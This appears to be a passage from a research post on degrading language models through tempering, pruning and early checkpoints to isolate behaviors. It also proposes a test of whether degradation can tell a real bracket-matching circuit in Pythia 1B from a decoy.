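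Another reason for caution is that the LLC estimates were only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights. With an LLC of 150, a billion weights and a tolerance of 0.5 nats, the formula gives less than a millionth of a bit per weight, but a rounding scheme of this kind needs at least one bit per weight. The theory applies to very small rises in loss, so here it supports the direction of the relationship but not its size.

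The samples behind the estimates were also heavily damaged. Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30, so an estimate of 150 means the samples' loss was 5 nats above the trained model's. Such settings may be useful for comparing checkpoints, but they would destroy most of the behaviors a researcher might want to isolate by tempering.

### Combining an early checkpoint with tempering

Vaintrob's suggestion of tempering an early checkpoint depends on short training and tempering having opposite effects. In this simplified picture, short training produces simpler solutions that rely more on memorization, while tempering favors efficient, general ones.

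Under the retention rule, tempering at nβ = 10,000 keeps a behavior if it lowers the loss by more than about 0.0009 nats per unit of LLC. In this hypothetical example, the researcher wants to study copying.

| Behavior | Emergence time | Loss saved | Added to LLC | Saved per unit of LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting certain passages | Step 2,000 | 0.001 | 20 | 0.00005 |
| Copying repeated phrases | Step 5,000 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.004 |
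| A general algorithm | Step 20,000 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.01 |

Tempering the checkpoint from step 10,000 at nβ = 10,000 should isolate copying. That checkpoint lacks the algorithm, and tempering should remove the recitation. Neither method can isolate copying alone, because every checkpoint with copying also has recitation, and any temperature that removes the algorithm also removes copying.

A behavior may save less loss or constrain fewer weights at step 10,000 than at the end of training, so the researcher has to measure both at the checkpoint being tempered. The temperature also needs adjusting. Earlier Pythia checkpoints tolerated more quantization, so they may need more noise to reach a given rise in loss.

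A bigger problem is that training is unfinished at an early checkpoint, so the sampler's gradient steps can still lower the loss a lot. Sampling could therefore continue the training and start to build the algorithm that the researcher chose the checkpoint to avoid. Testing for the algorithm throughout sampling would reveal this. A stronger pull toward the starting weights would slow it down, but if the pull is too strong, only random noise remains.

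Adding pruning to an early checkpoint may be less useful. If pruning does tend to remove late-learned behaviors first, both methods leave out the same kind of behavior.

### A proposed test: bracket matching in Pythia 1B

This proposed experiment, which nobody appears to have run, would test whether degradation can distinguish a real circuit from a spurious one. Bracket matching is a good task for the test because Ji and colleagues have already used interventions to identify a 26-component circuit for it. The test also needs a decoy, a set of components outside the circuit whose removal lowers the full model's bracket accuracy about as much as removing the circuit does.

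The decoy has to match the circuit's effect, because matching only the number of components could be misleading. When Lo and colleagues removed randomly chosen neurons from one model, its F1 score fell from 0.443 to 0.219, a larger drop than when they removed the same number of neurons tied to a concept.

The experiment would go as follows:

1. Choose target losses on ordinary text, such as 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 nats above the final model's. The text should contain no brackets and should not overlap with the samples used for pruning or tempering.
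2. For each target, find the checkpoint with the closest loss. Prune the final model with Wanda until it reaches the same loss, without retraining it. Temper the final model to that loss too, and accept the samples only if halving the step size leaves their loss about the same.
3. Make two random controls at each target loss, one by adding noise to all the weights and one by zeroing weights at random.
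4. In every model, switch off the circuit and then, separately, the decoy. Measure the drop in bracket accuracy, E, and the rise in loss on ordinary text, D.

Matching the loss is important because different pruning methods can damage a model by very different amounts at the same sparsity. When Wang and Bagci removed half the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose by 30% with Wanda (a loss increase of about 0.26 nats) and more than a hundredfold with magnitude pruning (at least 4.6 nats).

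Bracket accuracy should count only the four closing brackets, each correct equally often, so that guessing scores 25%. For each model, the researcher then calculates

effect kept = E/E₀ and damage kept = D/D₀,

where E₀ and D₀ are the values for the undamaged model. Suppose switching off the circuit originally lowers accuracy by 50 points and raises the loss by 0.40. If the figures after tempering are 45 points and 0.06, the circuit keeps 90% of its effect but only 15% of its collateral damage. A reasonable standard for passing would be at least 80% of the effect and at most 20% of the damage. These limits are arbitrary, so the researcher should fix them in advance.

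| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The circuit passes and the decoy fails | Isolation |
| The circuit and the decoy both pass | Artifact, because the test would approve a spurious circuit |
| The effect and the damage shrink together | A weaker model, but no isolation |
| The circuit passes in only a few random samples | Artifact of those samples |
| The circuit also passes in the random controls | Isolation, but the more selective method has no advantage |
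| A tempered model has a lower loss on brackets than the original | Artifact, because the sampler has trained the model |
| A checkpoint matches brackets, but switching off the circuit hardly matters | An earlier mechanism that differs from the final one |

Random noise is a control here, but *Why you should try degrading NN behavior in experiments* also lists it as a possible way to degrade a model. If noise isolates the circuit as well as tempering does, researchers could use it instead and would not need the sampler.

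A single random sample would not be enough, because Wang and Bagci found that accuracy on the same test typically differed by about 12 percentage points between two runs of random damage of the same type and strength. If the variation is roughly normal, its standard deviation is about 10 points, so averaging ten samples would reduce the standard error to about 3 points.

Experiments should report results for each type of bracket separately. In *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) examined a network that named animals and artefacts. Cutting connections impaired naming in general, while adding noise to the weights impaired animal names more. With a different set of training items, cutting connections impaired artefact names more. They traced these differences to statistics of the training items, such as how many features each category had. If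 noise and pruning damage round and square brackets differently, the difference could likewise come from how often each type appears in the training data.

The test should also cover more than one training run, since the circuit or its timing could be specific to one seed. Van der Wal and colleagues repeated runs only for models with up to 410 million parameters, so a researcher would have to find the circuit again in those smaller models, if they can match brackets.

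A real circuit could still fail if the model also uses it for other things. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) trained a model on bracket-like strings before natural language, and pruned half of its attention heads to find the subnetwork that handled the strings. After language training, this subnetwork did better on language modeling and grammar than the remaining heads or random selections of heads. If Pythia's bracket circuit also helps with grammar, switching it off should still raise the loss on ordinary text, even in a well-chosen degraded model. The researcher could check whether the remaining damage is concentrated in sentences with nested clauses, which would suggest shared use rather than a spurious circuit.
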